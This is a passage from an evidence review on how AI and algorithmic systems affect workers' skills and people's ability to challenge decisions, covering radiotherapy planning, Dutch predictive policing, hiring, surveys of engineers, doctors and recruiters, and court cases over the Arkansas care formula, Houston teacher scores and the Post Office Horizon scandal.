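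Only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves, and they described the loss from memory. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues had no test results from before or after. The unmatched balance sheets are firmer evidence because they don't depend on memory, but a badly planned change of software can cause such problems for a skilled team too. The case makes the loop believable but doesn't show how much of the trouble came from lost skill and how much from the missing function.

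### Cancer specialists and "intuition rust"

The accountants discovered their loss of expertise after the fact, but Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) tried to detect one as it happened. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, they followed a hospital group with five sites in North America through its first year of routine use of a commercial AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans.

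A radiotherapy plan must deliver enough radiation to destroy a tumour while sparing the organs around it. A radiation oncologist directs the patient's care, a dosimetrist works out the plan, and a physicist looks after the machines. The study involved 15 oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

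By the hospital's own measures, the system was a success, with planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But within a few months, some staff began to describe a change that these measures didn't capture. A senior oncologist said he used to sense straight away when something was off in a complex plan, but that this now happened less often. "My intuition is rusting," he told the researchers. A physicist said the AI's suggestions had all started to look right, even when they weren't perfect. A dosimetrist who normally drew up three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two once she had seen the AI's.

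By the ninth month, at least three of the dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan from scratch in one workshop, they did, but it took them longer than it used to and they found it uncomfortable.

This is much weaker evidence of deskilling than a count of adenomas. Ehsan and colleagues call the exercise informal and report no earlier timings for comparison. People who attend a series of workshops about AI's effect on their profession may also start to notice signs of lost skill that they would otherwise have blamed on a bad week. The dosimetrist's change of habit is better evidence because the researchers saw it themselves. Still, making fewer candidate plans is a sensible response to a good first draft. It also gives dosimetrists less practice in comparing plans, which is probably how they learn to recognise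 a poor one.

The hospital's figures measured the staff and the AI together, so they could not show a loss of skill. An administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good. One dosimetrist worried about what would happen if the AI went down for a week, but the hospital had no figures on how staff would perform without it.

Veterans tended to ignore the AI's plan when a patient's anatomy was unusual, while some less experienced colleagues trusted it even in complex cases. Staff who start their careers with the system risk never developing the underlying skills at all, which is called never-skilling.

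#### A record of who decided what, when and why

Staff asked for a better way to judge the AI's suggestions, and the researchers added a panel beside its dose predictions. The panel showed which changes colleagues had made in similar cases, who had made them, when, and why. Ehsan and colleagues call this "social transparency". Only clinicians could see the record, and they could hide their names. The hospital kept the record separate from performance figures so that managers couldn't use it to monitor clinicians.

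One example concerned patients from abroad, whose visas can limit which treatments are practical. The AI had no data on visas. A doctor who saw that a colleague had changed an earlier plan because of a visa would know to check for the same problem.

The panel collected what the staff had learned about where the system went wrong and what information it lacked. Unlike most tools for explaining AI, it didn't show how the system had arrived at a plan. A vendor would struggle to supply this part of system understanding because it depends on the hospital's own patients. Without the panel, each clinician would have kept this knowledge in their head.

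The staff reported that the panel made them less inclined to accept a plan just because the AI had suggested it. Some said watching colleagues handle difficult cases had sharpened their own manual skills. Seeing others override the system also reminded them how quickly they had been approving its plans.

Staff could also show the record to other people. One oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed. When administrators questioned whether each shift needed two physicists, staff used the logs to argue that it did, and Ehsan and colleagues report that this helped prevent a staffing cut. Nobody at the accounting firm could have made such a case, because nobody had kept track of what the people there contributed.

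But using the record this way can bias it. A dosimetrist in a later workshop described every documented rejection of the AI's plan as evidence that the hospital needed her. Someone who fears for their job has a reason to write down the system's mistakes and leave out the occasions when it was right and they were wrong. A hospital would need to record both kinds of case to know how often the AI fails.

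It is also unclear whether the panel protected anyone's skill. Every account of its benefits comes from people who used it, and the study had no comparison group without it. Staff were reviewing its logs in a workshop in the sixth month, three months before the dosimetrists said they had become slower. The panel may well have made them more careful about the AI's plans, but reading why a colleague changed a plan is not the same as making one. A few people had decided to keep in practice on their own, for instance by planning one case a week without the AI.

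The vendor's designers still knew how the system worked, and the clinicians now had a shared account of its failures. Combining the two kinds of knowledge would have let the hospital do more than work around the errors. One physicist wanted the system to become less confident wherever he kept overriding it, but it could not do this. Until somebody who can change the model sees the overrides, the staff have to keep catching the same mistakes and stay skilled enough to do so.

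### How Dutch intelligence officers came to direct patrols

The hospital's staff explained the AI's failures to one another, whereas in the Dutch police, explaining a model's output became a separate job. The people who did it gained more influence than anyone had planned. The police were using a simple statistical model in the 2010s, so the technology is dated, but the case is still one of the most detailed accounts of what happens when one group has to interpret a system for everyone else.

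The police's own data scientists finished the first version of the Crime Anticipation System in 2013. It divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres, predicted where and when crimes such as burglary, car theft and robbery were most likely, and coloured the risky squares on a map. In *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, Waardenburg (2021) studied its use in one large city for 31 months from October 2016. She spent 565 hours with the staff who worked with the map, held 33 formal interviews, and eventually did some of the work herself.

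Police managers were supposed to use the predictions to plan patrols, but they rarely looked at the map. One told a colleague, "You lost me at http." So the police gave the task to a back-office group that had previously looked up crime numbers and suspects on request. The job had low status, and one member called it a shelter for officers with bad backs or illnesses. The police renamed the group's members intelligence officers and asked them to make the predictions meaningful.

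#### From copying predictions to replacing them

At first the intelligence officers acted as messengers. They clicked through 168 combinations of crime type and time each week, typed every prediction into a document and passed it on. Managers found the lists too long and wanted to know what explained the predictions.

The intelligence officers then tried to become interpreters, which meant learning about both the model and police work. They made good progress with police work, asking local officers what kinds of locks and street lighting an area had and searching the databases for suspects. They learned almost nothing about the model. One wanted to know which variables had turned a square red, and another said that even the top three would help. The data scientists sent them a link to the full list of variables, but didn't think the intelligence officers needed to understand the model, only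 to find the causes of the crimes it predicted.

Waardenburg treats the model as opaque by nature, and reports that even the data scientists could not follow its reasoning in practice, given the amount of data and the number of predictions. But the model was a logistic regression, which is one of the easier kinds to take apart:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Here p is the probability of an event such as a burglary in a given square. The x's are 47 facts about the square, such as the average house price or the time since the last burglary, and the b's are weights that the model learned from three years of data. To find the top three reasons for a red square, a programmer could work out how far each of the 47 products of b and x was above its average for all squares, and pick the three largest. The officers' request was therefore probably feasible, and they couldn't see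 the reasons partly because of a decision about what to show on the screen. Even so, a large contribution from house prices wouldn't have explained why burglars were coming, and a modern neural network has no simple sum that can be broken down this way. An organisation that is told its model is a black box should still ask whether anyone has tried to find the reasons for its predictions.

The intelligence officers could not explain the predictions, so they began to replace them. They ran their own reports on recent crimes, looked for patterns and based their recommendations on what they found. "We don't refer to CAS anymore," one said of the prediction system. Waardenburg calls officers in this final role curators. Managers nearly always followed their recommendations. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, a 2022 article by Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, is based on this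 fieldwork.

| Group | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of local crime | Part in directing patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | How they had built it | Little | Supplied the map |
| Intelligence officers | Which squares turned red, but not why | Growing, from databases and local officers | Chose the places, times and sometimes suspects |
| Police managers | Almost none | Good | Nearly always accepted the recommendations |
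| Neighbourhood officers | Almost none | Detailed | No longer drew up the lists of tasks |

#### Human choices that looked like the algorithm's

*Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper on the same fieldwork, gives examples of how the intelligence officers chose which areas to recommend. One day the map showed two familiar burglary areas and two new ones, and an intelligence officer asked a colleague which to recommend. They picked the new ones because patrols would get bored if they always went to the same places. This may have been a good idea, since a patrol that ignores its instructions doesn't prevent burglaries, but the choice wasn't based on where a burglary was most likely.

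Patrol officers saw only a tidy slide at their briefing. It reflected a colleague's judgment, but many trusted it because they thought it was the work of a powerful machine. One had heard how many variables the system used and concluded that it must be "a monster". Another came to regard a neighbourhood officer's advice as subjective compared with the data.

On another occasion, the system predicted a high level of nuisance. An intelligence officer searched the databases for someone who might be responsible and added him to the slide. Several officers at the briefing knew the man and objected that he was a far more serious criminal, so it made no sense to watch him for nuisance. Their commander replied that the information came from the intelligence department, so there was surely a good reason for it, and the discussion ended there.

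The officers had noticed a possible error and could explain it, but they weren't heard. The suspect was in an even worse position, because he had no way of knowing that he was on the slide or that a person had put him there. The data scientists had kept data about individuals out of the model to prevent profiling. That safeguard worked inside the software, but an intelligence officer then added an individual by hand. An auditor who inspected only the model would have found nothing wrong.

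The intelligence officers improved matters in some ways. They noticed absurd results, such as predictions of car burglary in places where cars weren't allowed. They brought local knowledge that the model lacked, and they could explain their own recommendations, whereas nobody could explain the map's. Fieldwork can't settle whether their choices prevented more crime than the model's would have. The main harm arose because the people receiving the recommendations didn't know whose judgment they were following, so they didn't question it as they would have questioned a colleague's.

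In Erasmus School of Law's *AI in policing*, Marc Schuilenburg, who chaired a working group for the Dutch police's scientific advisory board, observes that algorithms now make some decisions in police work instead of only assisting with it. Where that happens, nobody reviews the model's predictions before they reach the patrol. This stops staff from passing off personal choices as predictions, but it also stops them from rejecting foolish predictions.

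The benefits office could easily acquire an interpreter of its own. Caseworkers who have to explain a score of 22 will ask whichever colleague seems to understand the system, and that colleague will give a plausible answer. Suppose the colleague tells the ice-cream seller that her score is low because self-employed people often submit incomplete records. She may then spend weeks collecting receipts, when the real problem is that the model treated her summer earnings as a whole year's. A wrong explanation can harm her more than no explanation, because she will try to disprove something that didn't affect the decision.

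### Developers who had to bring the experts back

In these three cases, the system was already finished when the operators began working with it. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) covers an earlier stage. It is a two-year study of developers building a machine learning system to help a large international organisation choose job candidates. The study also predates the current generation of AI.

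The developers set out to do without the knowledge of the organisation's hiring experts, which was much of the appeal of using machine learning. Waardenburg notes that people expected it to produce knowledge that was new and more objective than an expert's. A model that copied the recruiters would have copied their prejudices too. But the developers also needed a system that was useful for hiring, so they went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it, and ended up combining it with machine learning.

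Data alone would fall short because a model can find out what successful employees have in common only after somebody has decided who counts as successful. Somebody also has to judge whether a pattern in the data is relevant to the job. The developers could not make these decisions well by themselves, and the experts had to think about how they had been making them. Van den Broek and colleagues describe this as mutual learning. Because the designers kept needing to ask the operators, expertise didn't simply move from one group to the other, as it had in the accounting firm.

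This gives developers their own reason to care whether a system's users stay skilled. The hiring experts had spent years choosing candidates without a model, so they could correct the developers. Developers who come back for help after a decade of automated decisions may find fewer people who can give it. Gerlach and Lange predict this decline in repair knowledge.

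## What workers and managers report in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews are better evidence of how work has changed than of what anyone can still do unaided. Asking staff whether they still have their skills costs much less than following them for two years, and they can report things that output figures don't show, such as a junior no longer asking questions. But people often misjudge their own skill, and many who fear losing it have not lost it. Those who volunteer for a study of AI may also have stronger views than their colleagues.

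### Engineers at Anthropic

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about working with its AI model, Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 records of staff using its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic (2025) published the results as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*.

Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier. But more than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work.

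Many respondents said they could now do work outside their speciality. One engineer, who normally wrote the parts of a program that users never see, built a complex user interface with Claude and surprised the designers. "I just prompted it," the engineer told them. Someone can deliver an interface this way without learning to build one, though others said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning.

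Some workers worried that they were losing practice. One pointed out that people who debug a hard problem by hand learn how the system works by reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant to the problem, whereas Claude takes them straight to the fault. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall them instantly, but now had to ask the AI.

Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may weaken. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". Bainbridge made a similar argument about control rooms. One employee worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to code alone. A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only an experienced person would have recognised the problem.

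Staff stepped in less often between February and August 2025. In an average session, the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1, and the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from about 10 to 21.

Others saw little to worry about. One engineer admitted to getting worse at software engineering but said the skills could come back if needed. That is a prediction, and recovery could be slow, since the accountants who lost their software needed about two years before their skills were clearly improving. Another engineer doubted that people would ever go back to coding as they did before AI. That may well be true, but engineers who never write code again may still need to understand it to check Claude's code. Anthropic does not report how many people held each view.

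The staff were also rating their employer's product, and the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, begins by asking for their names. It then asks them to recall their AI use a year earlier by choosing one of five bands, each 20 percentage points wide, so the 28% is an average of rough guesses. About half the respondents answered a general post on the company's chat channels. The rest answered a direct message, to which 31% of recipients replied. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond.

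### How the engineers' reports compare with measurements

Anthropic found some support for the productivity estimates in its own records. Completed code changes per engineer per day rose by 67% when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. But more changes don't necessarily mean more valuable work, and staff said they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude.

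METR, an AI research nonprofit, found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up on code they knew well. Anthropic replies that its staff tend not to give Claude the kinds of tasks that developers in METR's study struggled with. This is plausible, but the survey didn't test it.

The worry about lost learning has better support. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, engineers with AI fell furthest behind those without it on debugging, which is consistent with people learning while they look for a fault.

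A senior engineer at Anthropic was more hopeful about juniors, who now took many of their questions to Claude and, the engineer thought, learned faster. The experiment gives only limited support for this view, since even people who asked the AI only about concepts learned no more than those without it. But those without AI had time to read the instructions, whereas a junior at work may have to wait for a busy colleague, so Claude could still be an improvement.

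People can also fail to notice a loss, as the Turkish pupils with the open chatbot did. If the accounting firm had surveyed its staff before it cancelled its software, it might have concluded that they had lost no expertise.

### Whose skills doctors worry about

In March 2026, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States for Wolters Kluwer, which sells software and reference information to hospitals. Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) found that 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses were concerned about deskilling from over-reliance on AI. The company has a commercial interest in clinicians' caution, because the report lists its own product UpToDate among the trusted sources clinicians use to check AI answers.

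Lenharo reported these figures as the share of doctors and nurses worried about losing their own skills, but the published question, "How concerned are you about deskilling?", doesn't specify whose skills. The American Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, did ask about this separately. The results below come from its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 US doctors in January and early February 2026. Of these, 1,163 answered the question about skill loss.

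| Whose skills might suffer | Doctors choosing 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of concern |
|---|---|
| Current medical students and residents | 70% |
| Their colleagues | 40% |
| Their own | 28% |

The share of doctors with some worry about skill loss rises to 88% if it includes those who were only mildly concerned. Surveys of US doctors in the same three months can therefore produce a headline figure of 28%, 77% or 88%, depending on the question and how much worry counts.

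The doctors may be right that trainees are most at risk, since trainees have the most left to learn. It is harder to explain why more doctors worried about their colleagues' skills than about their own, because every doctor is somebody else's colleague. A doctor with thirty colleagues might reasonably expect at least one to lose skill, but many doctors probably also think they are less vulnerable than average. Doctors with under ten years in practice were more likely to worry about their own skills (35%) than those with over thirty (21%).

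Specialists can worry about AI eroding skills before they have used it much. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 doctors in ten countries who perform procedures on the lungs. AI was still uncommon in their field, yet 73% were concerned that it would erode their procedural skills and 83% that it would hold back trainees. Marchi and Corbetta stress that they measured perceptions and collected no data on competence. They also used professional networks to choose the 150 people they invited.

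Only 38% of these specialists already knew the term "automation bias", which means trusting a machine's output too readily. After reading a definition, 81% agreed that it mattered in their work. Marchi and Corbetta see this as a gap in education. The questionnaire may also have prompted some of the agreement, since few doctors would call a danger irrelevant just after reading about it.

Lenharo cites the 77% alongside the fall in unaided detection among Polish endoscopists and suggests that the fear might be justified. However, the two figures mostly concern different uses of AI. In the AMA survey, 39% of doctors used AI to summarise research and standards of care, while 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. A family doctor who lets AI draft visit notes might lose some skill, but we can't learn from a study of colonoscopy which skill or how much. None of the three surveys tested anyone's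 skills, so we don't know whether the doctors who worry are the ones getting worse.

### What executives see

Some senior executives also report skill loss. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group article, describes a survey of 70 senior executives in several industries. Half said they already saw deskilling in their organisations, and more than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. Almost 90% pointed to staff relying on AI output without challenging it, 53% to juniors developing more slowly, and 33% to less mentoring and knowledge sharing. Only one in ten companies had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives to deal with the problem, and a third had never explicitly discussed it.

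BCG sells advice on managing staff and adopting AI, and the article recommends six strategies. The article doesn't explain how BCG chose the executives or what they counted as deskilling. Even in a random sample of 70, a figure of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Executives also rarely watch their staff work without AI. They are more likely to see a report that nobody has questioned, or to hear "the AI suggested it" when something goes wrong. Either could come from staff who can still do the work but have stopped making the effort. It is mildly encouraging, though, that half of BCG's executives were looking at more than the output, which the accounting firm's managers had not done.

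BCG surveyed more than 11,000 workers in 14 markets. Of these, 47% said they now spent more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself (Consultancy.com.au, 2026), and only 36% felt they had received enough training (BCG, 2026). People can probably report how they spend their time more accurately than how skilled they are. If the 47% is roughly right, many workers now supervise tasks they seldom practise.

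### Seniors and juniors in software firms

Experienced software engineers often say that AI helps them and harms their junior colleagues. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and telecoms. One, in financial analytics, described a "K-shaped" outcome in which senior engineers become much more productive with AI, while juniors become less effective because they don't understand the system well enough to check the generated code. Another, in government IT, complained that juniors accept shallow solutions and bloated code. An engineering lead at a bank said that employees who hand their core thinking to AI lose the ability to evaluate its answers.

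Bosch and colleagues interviewed no juniors, and customer support showed the reverse pattern, with the weakest agents gaining the most. Both accounts could be accurate because the work differs. A customer usually reacts to a poor reply within minutes, but poor code may run for months before it fails. Somebody therefore has to judge the code in advance, which a senior engineer is better placed to do.

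For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six engineers in South Korea with at least six years' experience and eight students or recent graduates about to enter the profession. Yu and Moon describe a pattern of "absorption", in which seniors working with AI now do the minor bug fixes and routine features that once went to juniors. Juniors then no longer learn, as their predecessors did, by struggling with small problems. Garicano and Rayo's model describes the same exchange of simple work for training.

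Students could not easily avoid the problem by working without AI, because using it had become normal in their university courses. Yu and Moon also found that seniors and juniors saw the situation so differently that neither group was likely to correct it alone.

All 14 participants came from the researchers' own networks, and the juniors had not yet started work, so they couldn't report what happens to juniors inside firms. South Korea is also unusual, with very high use of AI at work and little open recruitment of junior engineers. Yu and Moon acknowledge that employment in entry-level jobs exposed to AI was already weakening in early 2022, before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole cause.

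Feng and colleagues found that employed junior developers swung between relying on AI too much and avoiding it, and that company policy influenced them more than their own preferences did. Prather and colleagues found that student programmers who struggled while using AI often believed they had done better than they had. If a firm asks such beginners how they are doing, those who most need help might therefore be the least likely to report a problem.

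### Recruiters who did not notice AI changing their criteria

Workers can also misjudge how much of a decision is still theirs. Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 people who hire staff in the United States (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026). Nearly all felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions and that AI only did low-level tasks. But they also described using it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise what candidates had said.

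One director of recruitment, with 27 years' experience, insisted that his team didn't use AI for "real decisions in hiring". But the team had Google's Gemini transcribe conversations with the hiring manager, pick out the themes, and use them to draft the interview questions and scoring guide. He said they didn't have to do much after that. Another recruiter said she could "almost blindly" pass on the candidates her AI agent had approved, yet still felt in control because the agent followed her instructions. A third put AI summaries of interviews in candidates' files for the hiring manager, and said people very rarely went back to the transcript.

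Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" because it sets the terms of a decision before people think they have begun to make it. The contradiction came out only because the interviewers asked the recruiters to describe their work step by step. On a questionnaire, the director would have confidently denied that AI made hiring decisions. But the researchers relied on the recruiters' accounts and did not compare the AI's scoring guides with ones people had written, so they can show that AI helped set the criteria, but not how often it changed who got the job.

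Some recruiters had gained skills by using AI. One learned Excel by having ChatGPT write complicated formulas and explain why they failed, and can now write a lookup formula herself. Another asks AI to explain unfamiliar technologies in plain language so she can talk to engineers without embarrassing herself. She also said that proper training would have taught her much more, and that when she used AI-written screening questions she was "just reading from a prompter".

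The juniors seemed more dependent. A recruiter with one year's experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she feared being unable to do her job without it. When the interviewers asked which tasks people should keep away from AI, she couldn't think of any. Surati and colleagues conclude that deskilling was particularly severe among juniors, though "never-skilling" is probably the better word for somebody who started a year ago. The interviews also included very few people that new to the job.

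The director gave the clearest example of a changed criterion. His team had used an AI-written scoring guide without reviewing it, and the seventh item didn't belong. By the time they asked him whether they should have questioned the candidates about that item, the guide had already produced inappropriate rankings. A candidate who lost out because of it would have had little chance of finding out why, since the people who scored her hadn't noticed the item either.

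## Court cases and inquiries on whether affected people could challenge a system

Unlike the job candidate with the faulty scoring guide, some people discover that a system has treated them wrongly, and a few take the organisation to court. Lawsuits and public inquiries can uncover facts that interviews can't, because judges and inquiry chairs can make an organisation hand over documents and can question its staff under oath.

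Most of the best-documented cases don't involve machine learning. Arkansas applied fixed rules to home care, Houston rated teachers with a statistical model of test scores, and the British Post Office ran ordinary accounting software. Only Amsterdam trained a machine learning model, for welfare applications. People struggled to challenge the older systems because the method was secret or nobody in the organisation understood it. Those reasons had little to do with the technology, so the older cases are still relevant.

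### A formula for home care in Arkansas

Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays carers to help disabled people in Arkansas wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses used to visit each person and decide how many hours of care they needed, up to 48 a week in a programme for the elderly and 56 in one for younger people. In 2016 the state merged the two programmes and took away the nurses' discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Staff still visited with a long questionnaire, but a formula now sorted each person into a group based on their answers and diagnoses, and the group determined their hours. Most people were limited to fewer than 40 hours a week.

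The people affected noticed immediately. *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017), by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which gives free legal help to people who can't afford it, describes seven of them. They lost an average of 43% of their care although their health had not improved, and had to go without meals or sit in their own waste. Nobody they dealt with could tell them why. The nurses' answer was "It's not me; it's the computer," Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at the organisation, recalled in the investigative article *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*.

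Legal Aid had to sue to learn how the formula worked. Its lawyers questioned witnesses under oath and compared their clients' answers from one year to the next. They found that only about 60 of the questionnaire's items affected the result. For some people, scoring three instead of four on one of those items meant losing dozens of hours a month. De Liban also kept a list of absurd results, including a case where an assessor recorded no foot problems for a person because that person was an amputee.

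In court, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had led the design of the formula, whether he could work out one client's group himself from her answers. Fries looked at the file of Ethel Jacobs, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the system had used the wrong calculation for her. A software vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes. The case also revealed a separate mistake in how the software handled cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people wrong results and mostly lowered their hours.

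Fries knew the formula, the vendor had turned it into software, and the state's staff used the results, but nobody had checked that the software matched the formula. The state could have checked without a lawsuit by asking Fries to work through a few dozen files.

Legal Aid won in court mainly on procedure. In 2016 a federal judge, D.P. Marshall, found that the state had not properly explained the cuts to the people affected. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reported that he later ordered the state to repay the $8,007.30 Legal Aid had spent on questioning witnesses. De Liban told the court that his side had also spent hundreds of hours on the case, so the full cost was much higher. A hearing officer had also overturned the cut for Bradley Ledgerwood, the other plaintiff, but that decision left the formula in place for everyone else.

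Ledgerwood and six others then sued in a state court, arguing that the state had adopted the formula without properly telling the public. Before filing this suit, Legal Aid had offered three times in writing to meet officials, who refused. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula until it had followed the correct procedure. A week later he again ordered it to stop, and to explain why he shouldn't hold it in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge: End care-hours setup* (2018).

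The state also couldn't go back to letting nurses use their discretion, because a federal official wrote that this was not allowed, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The state later replaced the formula, but the disputes continued. In 2023, it settled another suit, over reduced home care, for $460,000 and promised to change its procedures to avoid improperly cutting benefits again, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas.

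This doesn't prove that the nurses had been fairer than the formula. State officials argued that the formula was more objective than a nurse's opinion and said that a substantial percentage of people had gained hours. Recipients replied that the state couldn't produce data on how many had gained or lost hours. The judges were deciding whether the state had given proper notice, so they didn't have to settle that dispute.

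### Teachers' scores in Houston

The Arkansas lawyers could question the formula's designer from an early stage, but teachers in Houston, Texas, faced a private company that treated its method as a trade secret. The school district paid the software firm SAS to score teachers with a "value-added" model, which predicts pupils' progress from their earlier test results and attributes any difference between predicted and actual progress to the teacher. The district used these scores to award bonuses and dismiss teachers.

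Seven teachers and their union, the Houston Federation of Teachers, sued in 2014. They had plausible reasons to think that some scores were wrong. According to the National Education Policy Center, the tests didn't always match what they had to teach, and the model left out influences such as parents. But a teacher who suspected an error couldn't prove it, because she could see her score and a list of her pupils but not the equations, the code or the full data on other teachers. The district couldn't check the score either, because, as Education Week (2017) reported, it had no way to see how SAS had calculated it.

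In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (Smith, 2017), a federal magistrate judge found that correcting a score was difficult even when everyone agreed it was wrong. The district had told teachers that to recalculate one person's score, it would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's results.

A teacher can't fully verify her own score without everyone's data, because her score depends on how other classes did. Suppose, in a simplified example, that three teachers' classes gain 10, 8 and 6 points. The average is 8, so the teachers score +2, 0 and −2. If the third class turns out to have gained 12 points, the average rises to 10 and the scores become 0, −2 and +2. The second teacher has dropped from average to below average although nothing about her class has changed. In a district with thousands of teachers,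 one correction would hardly move anyone else's score, but a systematic error could move many.

Smith allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something important, such as a public job. He rejected their other claims because the law lets governments use fairly crude tools. He also accepted that SAS could keep its method secret. He reasoned that if a public body makes such serious decisions with a secret method, the remedy is to stop using the method for those decisions.

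The case settled before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge, according to the American Federation of Teachers, the national union. The school board had already declined to renew its contract with SAS, so the settlement mostly prevented the district from returning to the practice. It did not make the scores more accurate or establish whether any teacher's score had been right.

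The teachers' success was also unusual. Unions filed more than a dozen similar suits around the country at about the same time. Amrein-Beardsley, an education researcher and expert witness for the Houston teachers, writes that earlier challenges in federal court had failed. A teacher elsewhere with an equally doubtful score may have had no remedy.

### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

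In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Fujitsu knew about faults in the software. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run many of those branches, had to cover any shortfall the system showed. When Horizon wrongly showed money missing, the Post Office demanded repayment and prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015 (The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*).

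Sub-postmasters noticed the errors quickly because they were losing money. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for the money. He had no lawyer at the trial and could not prove that Horizon was at fault. In January 2007 the judge ruled against him, and he had to pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

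The law made it harder for criminal defendants to show a computer error. Until 2000, anyone using a computer record as evidence in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Courts have since presumed that it was, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this presumption, in simple terms, as "the computer is always right". According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had argued for the change in a consultation by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform.

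A defendant can in principle rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was working. But to show a fault, defendants needed records held by the prosecution or its supplier, Fujitsu. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing.

Computer Weekly first reported the problem in 2009, with the stories of seven sub-postmasters. That year Alan Bates, who had lost his branch after refusing to accept Horizon's figures, formed a campaign group with others. 555 people later sued the Post Office. Their IT expert worked through Fujitsu's error log and thousands of other technical records, some of which the Post Office had resisted handing over. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the early version of Horizon had not been remotely robust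 and that its bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal then began to quash convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more.

A public inquiry has since tried to establish who knew what. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) sat for 226 days, heard 298 witnesses and gave the parties nearly 2.3 million pages of documents. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covers the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. It concludes that Post Office bosses should have known that the system was faulty, and finds a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of what happened to them. The other five volumes will cover Horizon's history from its beginnings. In July 2026, the inquiry's chair said that they would appear together but were still "some months away" (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

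The presumption is still in force despite the scandal. The government asked for evidence on it in early 2025 but had published no outcome by September 2026. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed replacing it with a rule that courts could accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, had the impression that the minister wanted to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure.

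Such rules could make prosecutors disclose more about their software, but they probably can't abolish the presumption, because it is part of judge-made common law. The committee that writes the rules had no item on computer evidence at its June 2026 meeting, but it agreed there that its rules could not decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that also depends on the common law (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026)).

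The government's main argument for caution is that many prosecutions now rely on computer evidence, and having to prove that every device works could slow them down. Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and their criminal courts still function. Other lawyers think disclosure matters more than the presumption, because defendants could have rebutted the presumption if Horizon's known faults had been properly disclosed. That would probably have prevented many of the convictions. But defendants can only ask for the right documents if they know roughly what exists. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked in the same debate how an accused person could make their case without proper access to the system.

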